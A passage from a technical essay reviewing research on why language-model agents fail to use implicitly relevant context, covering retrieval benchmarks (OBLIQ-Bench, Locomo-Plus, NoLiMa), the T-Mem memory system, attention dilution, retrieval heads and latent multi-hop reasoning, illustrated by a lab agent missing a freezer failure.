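*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) provides the best evidence that search is a bottleneck. It compares how well systems find relevant documents with how well a model recognises them. Its five tasks use queries about properties that the documents don't state. In one task, the system must find tweets that imply a certain stance on a conflict. In another, it must find an exchange in a congressional hearing from a vague recollection without names or dates. A language model wrote most of the queries, with instructions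 to avoid the documents' distinctive vocabulary.

The agent in the experiment used GPT-5.2 and could search four times. Each time it wrote a new query, read the top 25 documents and made notes for the next search. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rank about 300 candidate documents that were certain to include the relevant ones. The table shows nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | BM25 | Best single search | GPT-5.2 agent | GPT-5.2 ranking candidates |
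|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearings | 0.0 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 91.3 |
| Stance in tweets | 0.2 | 13.2 | 21.5 | 43.6 |
| Errors in chatbot conversations | 0.6 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 43.1 |
| Mathematical technique | 2.9 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 32.9 |
| Writing style | 7.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 | 51.5 |

The hearings give the clearest result because the one correct passage for each query was known from the start. The agent got that passage, out of 213,650, into the top ten for only 18.5% of queries. When the candidates included that passage, GPT-5.2 almost always ranked it at or near the top. For the tweets, conversations and mathematics problems, a related model, GPT-5, helped decide which documents counted as relevant, so GPT-5.2 may have scored well on those partly because the two models judge relevance similarly.

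An agent's own searches helped when it could look for the hidden property using different phrasings. They helped little with chatbot errors, where the evidence is spread over many turns of a conversation. They made results worse for writing style, perhaps because rewriting a passage as a search query keeps its topic but loses its style.

Tchuindjo and colleagues' agent searched by embeddings. The problem is worse for an agent that uses grep, because its search terms have to match the text exactly. Even if the laboratory agent checked whether the samples were still good, it might search for contamination, wrong labels or a missing consent form before it searched for storage problems. And a search for "freezer" would find nothing if the technician had written "the minus eighty died on Friday", as many biologists would.

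The need to know what to look for also limits what OBLIQ-Bench shows about agents, because its queries specify the property, even if the documents don't state it. GPT-5.2's task was to find documents with that property, whereas nobody tells the laboratory agent to look for reasons the samples might be unusable.

### Locomo-Plus: removing the search

Researchers can test this explanation by skipping the search and giving the model everything. Li and colleagues did this in *Locomo-Plus*, the February 2026 benchmark in which a user who is preparing for an exam later asks about a television series.

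The dataset was built to defeat similarity search. Language models wrote two-line conversations, called cues, in which a person reveals a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value. People kept only the cues they judged worth remembering. A language model then wrote five remarks or questions for each cue, set at least a week later. It was told to avoid the cue's nouns and verbs and to produce something "humans can recall from, but similarity-based retrievers cannot".

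The researchers next used BM25 and MPNet, an embedding model, to score how similar the two texts in each pair were. They removed pairs that scored too high, although they don't report the cut-off. People then checked that a helpful reply required the cue, and the researchers inserted each pair into a long conversation from LoCoMo, an older benchmark that mostly asks about facts. Because the researchers filtered out pairs with similar texts, the low scores for embedding search are partly a result of the design. The comparison with models that received the whole conversation is more informative.

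| What the model received | Model | LoCoMo (facts) | Locomo-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five passages from embedding search | GPT-4o | 37.2–45.3% | 12.3–15.6% |
| Output of a memory system | GPT-4o | 57.2–59.6% | 14.9–17.2% |
| Whole conversation | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Whole conversation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 26.1% |

The ranges cover three embedding models and three memory systems. On the factual questions, GPT-4o scored almost 18 points higher with the whole conversation than with the best embedding search. On Locomo-Plus, it gained only 5.5 points and still failed 79% of the time. The cue was in its context during those failures, so search alone can't explain most of them. Both models were already old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

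Conversation length also causes difficulties, however. In a separate test with 100 cases of each type, Li and colleagues varied the number of turns. Recall of simple facts stayed about the same as the conversation grew, while performance on the implicit cues collapsed. The model may therefore have to do a kind of search within its context, which the second explanation covers.

#### Could the scoring be wrong?

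Some of the failures may result from how the benchmark grades replies. The benchmark is meant to accept any reply consistent with the cue, but the instructions to the language model that judges the replies require a reply to explicitly acknowledge the cue or adapt to it. Under these instructions, a generic reply that ignores the cue is wrong, even though it can easily be consistent with the cue.

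This matters because many of the "queries" aren't questions. In one example, a person is upset after their boss shouted at them over a mistake. Weeks later, they mention redesigning a workflow to prevent the same mistake and asking two colleagues to check it. "Good idea, a second pair of eyes always helps" would be a sensible reply, and bringing up the shouting might be unwelcome, but the judge would probably mark the sensible reply wrong. In another, somebody who was saving for a vintage car says that camping trips make them happier than buying things. A friend might well ask where they went camping.

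The exam example is different, because encouraging the user to start the series would go against their stated goal. Locomo-Plus combines both kinds of case in one score, so the score can't distinguish forgetting a cue from remembering it and leaving it out. The models also had no indication that their memory was being tested.

Li and colleagues checked the judge against two people. Its agreement scores with them were 0.80 and 0.82, while the two people's score with each other was 0.90. This suggests that the judge applies its instructions fairly reliably, but it doesn't show that the instructions identify bad replies. The 21% and 26% are best read as how often the models visibly used the cue. The true rate of acceptable replies is probably higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

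### T-Mem: storing the future use with the memory

*T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reports a score of 74.8% on Locomo-Plus with a memory system that does much of the inference in advance. When the system stores part of a conversation, a language model also writes short texts, called triggers, about what the memory concerns and when it might matter. A later request that doesn't resemble the memory can still match a trigger. In the paper's example, a user mentions a colleague's seafood allergy and, a month later, asks where to take the team for dinner. The stored allergy could have a trigger about choosing a restaurant.

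T-Mem has four types of trigger. Two belong to single facts and two to scenes, which are coherent stretches of conversation. The last column gives a possible example of each for the freezer message.

| Trigger | Stored with | Content | Possible trigger for the freezer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A fact | A broader concept that names the fact | "cold-storage failure" |
| Bridge | A fact | A situation in which the fact would matter | "shipment of frozen samples" |
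| Scene | A scene | Sentences describing its situation, object, event and emotion | "A technician reports that a freezer lost power." |
| Horizon | A scene | Sentences about future situations in which it would matter | "Someone plans to use or send material from the freezer." |

Entity and Scene triggers describe the memory in other words, which mainly helps with paraphrase. Bridge and Horizon triggers supply the missing inference. The Bridge trigger in the table shares "shipment" and "samples" with the researcher's request, so even a keyword search over the triggers would find it. T-Mem compares embeddings of the request and the triggers, and returns the original memory when a trigger matches. The model that writes the reply receives the memory but not the trigger.

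The idea has precedents in document search. Wei and colleagues describe SPIKE, which writes hypothetical search scenarios for each document before anyone searches. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) uses descriptions of hidden properties to train the retriever itself, though someone has to specify the relevant property for each task.

T-Mem's result is good evidence that selection matters. T-Mem used GPT-4o to write its replies, and GPT-4o scored 21.1% when given the whole conversation, which already contained every cue. Its score rose by over 50 points when T-Mem gave it a few selected passages instead. GPT-4o could evidently use many of the cues when it saw them with little other text. HyperMem, the best earlier memory system in the comparison, reached 48.6%.

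The scoring may exaggerate the gain. Giving a model a handful of retrieved memories strongly hints that it should mention them, and the judge gives credit for mentioning them. In one published case, a user who once planned a long trip to Japan says they enjoy visiting local historical sites. GPT-4o's reply brings up Japan, and the judge marks it correct. A reply about only the local sites would have been just as natural. The retrieved memory still had to be the right one, so the hint can't explain the whole difference between memory systems.

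Guo and colleagues also tested T-Mem with parts removed. The score fell to 62.3% without Horizon triggers and to 52.6% without both Horizon and Scene triggers, so writing down future uses clearly helped. But 52.6% is above HyperMem's score and more than three times the score of the memory systems that Li and colleagues tested, so much of T-Mem's advantage must come from something other than those triggers. The source is unclear, because removing any other single component lowered the score by at most three points.

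Removing the Entity and Bridge triggers together lowered the score by only 0.25 points. The researchers explain that every cue in Locomo-Plus is a short conversation, which favours triggers for whole scenes. The seafood allergy they use to motivate the system is a single fact and would depend on a Bridge trigger. Their experiments therefore don't show that Bridge triggers work, and the freezer message might need one.

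The benchmark is also not independent of the system, because three Tencent researchers, Weidong Guo, Hui Liu and Yu Xu, worked on both papers. The instructions for writing Scene and Horizon triggers take a "cue dialogue" of two short turns as input, which is exactly the form of the cues in Locomo-Plus. T-Mem's designers therefore knew the structure of the test very well, while the rival systems were built for other purposes. This doesn't make the result wrong, and the team has released its code and data, but a result on conversations that somebody else collected would be more convincing.

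The method also depends on predicting the right future requests. In the freezer example, a good model would probably predict shipments and experiments, but it might miss an insurance claim, or a colleague asking months later why one batch of results looks odd. The message would then have no suitable trigger for those requests, and the retriever would have to rely on ordinary similarity again. Storing each LoCoMo conversation took T-Mem about 970 language-model calls and about 1.56 million tokens, before anyone had asked a question.

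## Second explanation: attention finds repeated words more easily than related ideas

GPT-4o failed most of the Locomo-Plus tasks even with the whole conversation in its context. According to the second explanation, this happens because the model gives most of its attention to passages that repeat the task's words. When the laboratory agent prepares the shipment, messages about "March samples" would get nearly all the attention. The freezer message would get so little that removing it would barely change the result.

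### How attention works

A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every token as a vector. Each layer contains many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information relevant to the token, the key represents the information the token can provide, and the value is the information the head passes on.

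To decide how much an earlier token j matters to the current token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of j:

zᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √D

D is the number of entries in each key. The head then converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ)

The sum covers every token the head can attend to, so the weights add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by α.

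These formulas don't require the words to match. A model could learn matrices that give the freezer message a high score whenever someone ships frozen samples. According to the second explanation, though, models actually learn stronger matches for repeated words than for related ideas.

### How long contexts dilute a weak match

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores d points higher than each of n other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is then:

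e^d / (e^d + n)

| Score advantage d | Weight with 1,000 other tokens | Weight with 32,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.012 |

If a repeated word had an advantage of 10 and a latent link an advantage of 6, the head could use both in a short context. With 32,000 other tokens, the repeated word would still get 41% of the weight, while the latent link would get about 1%. To get half the weight, a token needs an advantage of ln n, where n is the number of other tokens. That is 6.9 for 1,000 other tokens and 10.4 for 32,000.

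Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. If at least m other tokens score within Δ of the relevant token, the relevant token's attention weight is at most 1 / (1 + m × e^−Δ). They also measured the effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They planted one error in a log of bank transfers, or a one-line bug in a program, and gradually lengthened the surrounding text. As the log grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, the average share of attention on the error fell from 0.46 to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. For the bug, the share fell from 0.64 to 0.12 and accuracy from 50% to 10%. A longer log also contains more transfers to check, so some of the lost accuracy may not be due to attention.

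The arithmetic above is simplified. Real tokens don't all have the same score, and the values 10 and 6 are illustrative. More importantly, the formula describes one head, while a trained model has hundreds of heads across dozens of layers. A later layer can use information that earlier layers added to a token's vector, so the tokens of the freezer message might already contain information about spoiled samples when a head compares them with the request. A head can also learn to produce larger differences between scores. *SSA* (2025) explains that softmax puts nearly all the weight on the top token once the gap is large enough.

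This sharpening has a limit. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores is bounded, however long the text gets. If that gap is at most δ, no token in a text of n tokens can get a weight above e^δ / n, so every head's attention must eventually disperse as n grows. They also trained a small single-head model to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. It attended sharply to the right item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

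The theorem doesn't establish how long the text has to be before dispersion becomes a problem, which depends on the size of δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two Gemma models, small open models from Google, as they processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. A head with an average δ can put at most 7% or 8% of its weight on any single token in the file. But the largest values were 14.8 and 32.7, and a head with a δ of 14.8 could still put about 99% of its weight on one token among 32,000. So the sharpest heads can pick a single word out of a long context, but whether they do so for a latent link depends on what they have learned to match.

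### Heads that copy words and heads that copy meanings

The idea that attention favours repeated words comes partly from research on induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the word appears twice. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. When the model reaches the second "w", an induction head in a later layer attends to the earlier "ax", because that token's vector shows that it followed a "w". The induction head then makes "ax" more likely to come next.

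In the laboratory's messages, an induction head that reaches "March" in the request would attend to the word after each earlier "March", which is usually "samples". It would not attend to the freezer message, because that message doesn't contain "March".

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that find a fact in a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and ask about it. In all four model families they examined, fewer than 5% of heads did most of the retrieval. When they disabled the top 50 of these retrieval heads, every model's score fell below 50%, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. In one example, the needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco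 is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, but without its retrieval heads, the model suggested going to the beach.

The method could only find heads that copy, so this is weaker evidence for the second explanation than it looks. A head counted as retrieving a token if it attended most to a token in the needle and the model then produced the same token. A head that attended to "freezer" and helped the model write "spoiled" would not have counted. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this copying test to describe retrieval heads.

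In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with about seven or eight billion parameters and found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or names as units of meaning. Token-level induction heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept-level heads attend to the end of the next word, where models tend to store information about the whole word.

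When researchers disabled the concept-level heads, models became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but they could still copy text exactly. Without the token-level heads, the models could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate, though this was less clear in one of the four models. With 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat.

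Feucht and colleagues also took the output of the concept-level heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". These heads evidently carry something close to the word's meaning, independent of its spelling in any language. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) likewise found a small set of heads that copy concepts, and removing them made models much less accurate at choosing the right pronoun.

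So attention can work with meaning as well as exact wording. But copying a meaning is different from finding a passage by its meaning. In the test that identified the concept-level heads, the word to be copied came after a string of random tokens, and the prompt then repeated that string, so a literal match still showed where the word was. In the translation test, the model may have found the next word from its position in a list of ten. The prompts were also short. The freezer message is one of hundreds, and no repeated string marks it.

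### NoLiMa: finding a fact without its words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find a passage, called the needle, when it shares no meaningful words with the question. In one example, the needle is a sentence saying that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering takes one latent hop, because the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which takes two hops, because the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles concern diets, such as one about a vegan, paired with a question about who can't eat a fish dish.

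In NoLiMa, about 7% of the question's words also occur in the relevant text, compared with about 90% in an ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test. The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books, and the researchers removed sentences that resembled the question's keywords or suggested another answer. They tested 58 needle-question pairs at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, for a total of 7,540 tests per context length.

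Each model's base score comes from contexts of 250 to 1,000 tokens. A model that answers correctly there has the necessary knowledge, so a lower score in a longer context must be related to the length. The researchers tested 13 models, all of which supposedly handled at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 had fallen below half their base score. The best, GPT-4o, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which supposedly handled two million tokens, stayed above 85% of its base score only up to 2,000 tokens.

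The clearest evidence for the second explanation comes from changing the wording of the question. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (names the opera house) | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One hop | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One hop, with four possible names | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
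| Two hops | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two hops, with four possible names | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

The model nearly always answered the direct question, which repeats the needle's keyword, so it could find a single sentence in a context of 32,000 tokens. The second hop was not difficult in itself, since the base scores were 97.7% for one hop and 96.7% for two. In a long context, however, the extra hop lowered the score by 30 points. This would be expected if a more distant association gives the needle a smaller advantage in attention score, because dilution affects small advantages first.

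The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence. The question still needs two hops, but it lists four names, three from the haystack and the correct one from the needle. Adding the names raised the score at 32,000 tokens from 25.9% to 87.2%, while guessing among them would score only 25%. The model could use each name to find a sentence and then check whether that person had been to Saxony, so it could search for a word instead of an idea. The list also narrows down the answer, so a faint signal from the needle may have been enough. Either way, the model could usually make the inference in a long context once the question contained a word from the right sentence.

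#### Distance, word order and misleading matches

Modarressi and colleagues tested whether the needle is hard to find because it is far from the question or because there is a lot of other text. They placed the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and varied the total length, so the amount of other text grew while the distance to the question stayed the same. On two-hop questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored much lower in longer contexts, but its scores hardly depended on the needle's exact position, so distance can't explain the drop. On one-hop questions, position mattered more, and scores were lower when the needle was further from the end.

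Longer contexts are also likely to contain more passages that resemble an answer, which may make the needle harder to find than the added length alone would. In *UNREAL* (2026), which always kept the needle in the context, adding passages chosen by a search system lowered NoLiMa scores more than adding the same number of random passages. Similar passages have higher scores in the formula, which reduces the needle's advantage d. The laboratory's archive contains many such passages.

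Models also did worse when the word order within the needle was inverted. In the default version, Yuki's name comes before the opera house. The inverted version says that the opera house is next to where Yuki lives. Because both versions state the same fact, this result rules out a purely semantic account, in which the only difficulty is knowing how the opera house relates to Dresden.

Modarressi and colleagues suggest that the cause is the direction of attention. In these models, each token can attend only to earlier tokens. When the name comes first, the vectors for "Semper Opera House" can include information about Yuki, so a model asked about Dresden can find the name there. When the opera house comes first, its vectors can't include the name, so the model has to rely on the information about the opera house in the later token "Yuki", which is a weaker clue. The freezer message would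 probably have the same problem if the technician wrote "It was off all weekend" and mentioned only later that "it" was the freezer.

In the last of these tests, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence that repeated the question's keyword, such as one saying that there was an article about Dresden in the newspaper. GPT-4o had previously stayed above 85% of its base score up to 8,000 tokens, but with the distracting sentence it did so only up to 1,000. So although literal matches can help models find the answer, an irrelevant one can draw them away from it. The laboratory agent is in a similar situation, because every message about the March samples is a literal match and none mentions the problem.

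#### Reasoning before answering

The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain its reasoning briefly before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). At 32,000 tokens, this raised the one-hop score from 56.2% to 60.6% and the two-hop score from 25.9% to 34.3%. Even models trained to reason did badly on the ten hardest pairs of needle and question. At 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's o1 fell from a base score of 99.9% to 31.1%, and o3-mini from 98.8% to 18.9%.

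Modarressi and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they argue that reasoning helps little because the question contains only one clue and can't be broken into simpler steps. A model could list famous buildings in Dresden, and once it wrote "Semper Opera House" it would have a literal match with the needle. GPT-4's reasoning helped keyword search on BRIGHT in a similar way. But the test left little room for such a list, because Llama was limited to three sentences and the reasoning models had 1,536 tokens for both their reasoning and their answer.

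### Looking inside the models

NoLiMa measures models' answers, and Modarressi and colleagues inferred the role of attention from the pattern of scores. They acknowledged that the mechanism needed further study. The same pattern could arise if the models attended to the needle but failed to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer contexts hurt performance even when models can find the relevant passage.

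Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used NoLiMa to look for attention heads that retrieve information from a needle without copying its words. They measured how much the information a head takes from the needle raises the correct answer's logit, rather than which tokens the head attends to, and subtracted the contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and makes the answer "Yuki" more likely gets a high score, even though it copies nothing.

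They then replaced the queries of the highest-scoring heads with an average query, so these heads' attention no longer depended on the question. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to the top 50 heads lowered the NoLiMa score from 0.401 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing it to the top 50 heads from the older copying test lowered the score to 0.292. The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training.

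The researchers chose heads that raise the score of the right answer, so disabling them was bound to hurt performance. As a control, they also disabled heads that contributed to the right answer mainly from text outside the needle, and this made almost no difference.

These results show that attention can do more than find repeated words. Models also have heads that can follow a latent link, and the older copying test misses at least some of the important ones. These heads may still be less reliable or more easily diluted than the heads that find repeated words. Gema and colleagues didn't test that, because they used contexts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and studied which heads a correct answer depends on, not why answers go wrong in longer contexts.

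### Repairing attention

If attention causes the failure, changing attention should reduce it. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, November 2026) changes attention by modifying how models represent position. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some parts rotate faster than others. Over a long distance, the fast parts complete so many turns that they no longer carry a consistent signal about distance. In one typical setting, 53 of 64 parts still carry a consistent signal at a distance of 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000.

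Their method runs the model twice. In the first run, it uses a few selected attention heads to rank every sentence by how strongly the question attends to it. In the second, it squeezes together the positions of low-ranked text between the top-ranked sentences and the question, which brings them closer to the question. It doesn't delete text, move text or retrain the model. The table shows the average accuracy on NoLiMa for contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

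| Model | Unmodified | With adjusted positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1% | 25.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 18.6% | 35.6% |

The improvement was usually smaller in the longest contexts. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B rose only from 4.0% to 8.3%. On two sets of ordinary questions about documents, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.6. In at least one of those sets, the questions share more words with their passages, so the difference fits the second explanation. But the method also raised Granite's score on a literal search among many similar keys from 66.0% to 85.1%, so it helps with more than latent links.

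It is less clear why the method works. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to distance, but two-hop scores in the last-2,000-token test fell even though the distance stayed the same. The two findings may be compatible, because squeezing positions together also blurs the order of the irrelevant text, which might make that text compete less for attention. Keeping only the five chunks that a separate model ranked most relevant raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 41.1%, so much of the method's benefit may come from reducing competition from irrelevant text.

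For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also tried marking the right sentence by hand. The average score was 47.3%, only 1.2 points higher than when they relied on the model's heads to find the sentence. Some heads evidently ranked the right sentence near the top even in the unmodified model, which usually answered wrongly. The researchers had selected these heads using other NoLiMa examples, so the heads may be less good at finding other kinds of clue. More than half of the answers were still wrong with the sentence marked by hand, so position can't be the whole problem.

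Bansal and colleagues tried a different repair on their bank logs and programs. After the model had processed the text once, they briefly trained only the matrices that produce its queries, using random excerpts from the same text. In the longest programs, which were about 10,000 tokens, this raised the share of attention on the bug from 0.12 to 0.35 and accuracy from 10% to 20.2%. Without the repair, the model had a similar share (0.38) and accuracy (21.6%) in contexts of about 2,000 tokens. This is some of the best evidence that attention matters here rather than length itself. However, the repair slightly lowered accuracy in short contexts, and the model still missed four out of five bugs in the longest programs.

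### Results for newer models

NoLiMa's original results are now mainly of historical interest. Modarressi and colleagues later added GPT-4.1, which scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000, compared with 69.7% and 56.0% for GPT-4o. But progress was uneven. At 32,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off fell from a base score of 94.4% to 48.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 90.1% to 24.5%.

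*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) adapts NoLiMa for contexts of up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens, and tests newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It uses only two of NoLiMa's five groups of needles, both of which rely on common sense rather than knowledge of places. A model has to answer the question and also cite the lines that support its answer, so a lucky guess doesn't count as a full success. Models cited incomplete evidence when two needles supported the answer. When the text contradicted what a model had learned in training, the gap between how often it answered correctly and how often it also cited the right lines widened. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model found every passage it needed.

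The laboratory agent's task is still harder than either version because the questions in both versions, like those in OBLIQ-Bench, specify what to find. A question about who can't eat a fish dish gives the model a reason to attend to diets, so its attention heads can form a query that matches "vegan". With the shipment request, even heads with sharp attention may never form a query that matches the freezer message unless the model has already begun to consider whether the samples are usable.

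## Third explanation: the model reads the rule but does not work out its consequences

An agent can read the freezer message, give it plenty of attention and still ship the samples. The third explanation is that the agent doesn't work out what the message means for the task.

The strongest argument for this explanation is that agents still do badly when they don't have to search. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as customer-service staff at a simulated bank. Claude Opus 4.5 completed at most 24.7% of the tasks when it had to search the bank's documents. When the researchers gave it exactly the documents each task required, leaving little irrelevant text to read, it completed 39.7%, and no other model did better.

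### Chains and fans

The consequences of a fact can form a chain or a fan. In a chain, each conclusion depends on the one before. For example, the freezer was off all weekend, so its contents thawed, so the March samples thawed, so they are unusable. In a fan, several consequences follow from the same conclusion, such as the four things the agent has to do once it knows the samples are unusable, from stopping the shipment to telling the recipient.

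Suppose an agent catches each of the four consequences in this fan with an independent probability of 0.9. It then catches all four with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A chain of four steps with the same odds also succeeds about 66% of the time, but missing one step blocks every later one. On average, the agent therefore catches only 77% of the consequences in the chain, compared with 90% in the fan.

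The laboratory agent must complete three steps in sequence and then take four separate actions that depend on them. If each step and action has a 0.9 probability of success, the agent gets everything right 48% of the time. In 27% of cases, it fails at one of the first three steps and takes none of the four actions.

The actions in a fan are probably not independent, because they all depend on the same chain. In this example, the agent takes each of the four actions 66% of the time. If the actions were independent, it would take all four 19% of the time, but it does so 48% of the time. GPT-5.2-pro's results on Implicit Intelligence show the same pattern, since it passed more scenarios than independence would predict from the share of criteria it met. An agent that cancels the courier may also treat the matter as closed and skip the other actions.

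An agent that catches each of four consequences 90% of the time could catch all four as rarely as 60% of the time, if it never misses more than one at once, or as often as 90%, if it always misses all four together. Some consequences are also easier to see than others. In the AirPods scenario, far more agents turned on mono audio than centred the balance.

### Why chains are hard to follow in a single pass

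A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, running the text through its layers once, from first to last. Suppose a model has to complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" without writing anything else first. It has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge, the unstated link between the question and the answer.

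The order of the layers matters because models seem to store many facts in particular layers. If a model recalls Lennon in layer 20 but stores the fact about his marriage in layer 10, it recalls him too late to retrieve that fact. Similarly, the laboratory agent would have to recognise the thaw in a layer before those that store what thawing does to the samples.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this problem. It gave Llama 2 models prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured how strongly the models recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder. Mentioning his song instead of another singer's strengthened the recall in about 70% of cases. Artificially strengthening the recall moved the answer closer to what the model says when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother in only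 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Larger models were better at the first step, recalling the singer, but not at the second, using that recall to answer the question about his mother.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, then looked for the layers where each hop takes place. They copied a model's internal vectors into another prompt that made the model describe what the vectors represented. When Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 of 40 on average and the answer around layer 17.

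They also studied questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model a second chance to use the bridge. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is good evidence that the order of the layers causes some failures, but 66% is generous because they counted a success if any of many pairs of layers worked. However, in two of the six models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model failed than when it succeeded.

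Later experiments showed that the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts very well, but did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born.

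If the only problem were the order in which the layers store the two facts, that order would be right by chance about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions. The researchers also forced Llama 3 8B to learn the first fact in its early layers and the second in later ones, and it still failed. They suggest that a model learns to use one form of "Hay" when producing it as an answer and another when looking up facts about Hay, so the output of the first hop doesn't work as the input of the second.

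In the same study, Llama 3 8B could combine the invented facts when both were in the prompt or had been in the same training document. When questions linked an invented fact to a real one, such as who created a fictional person's favorite programming language, it answered about 20% correctly, compared with close to zero by chance.

Models may also skip the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It might answer "the United States" only because it associates her with that country. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs of something similar inside two small, older models. In four-hop questions, the final answer often appeared in earlier layers than the first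 bridge, as if the model had recalled a likely answer from the wording and skipped the steps. They didn't find this in two-hop questions.

The shortcuts that spoil an experiment on reasoning would help the laboratory agent. Broken freezers and ruined samples probably occur together in many training texts, so a model may connect them in one step. The third explanation is therefore less convincing for the freezer than for an unusual chain of inferences that no training text covers.

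### Newer models and longer chains

Newer models are much better at combining facts without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

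Part of Gemini's score came from filler text in the prompt. Its two-hop score rose from 46% to 60% when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the question. The numbers contain no information about the question, so the model presumably used the extra tokens for computation. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

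Greenblatt also asked models to add up several separate facts, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades. This was easier than following a chain with the same number of facts, though by less than he expected. It is limited evidence that fans are easier than chains, because a sum has one answer, whereas the laboratory agent has to produce four separate actions.

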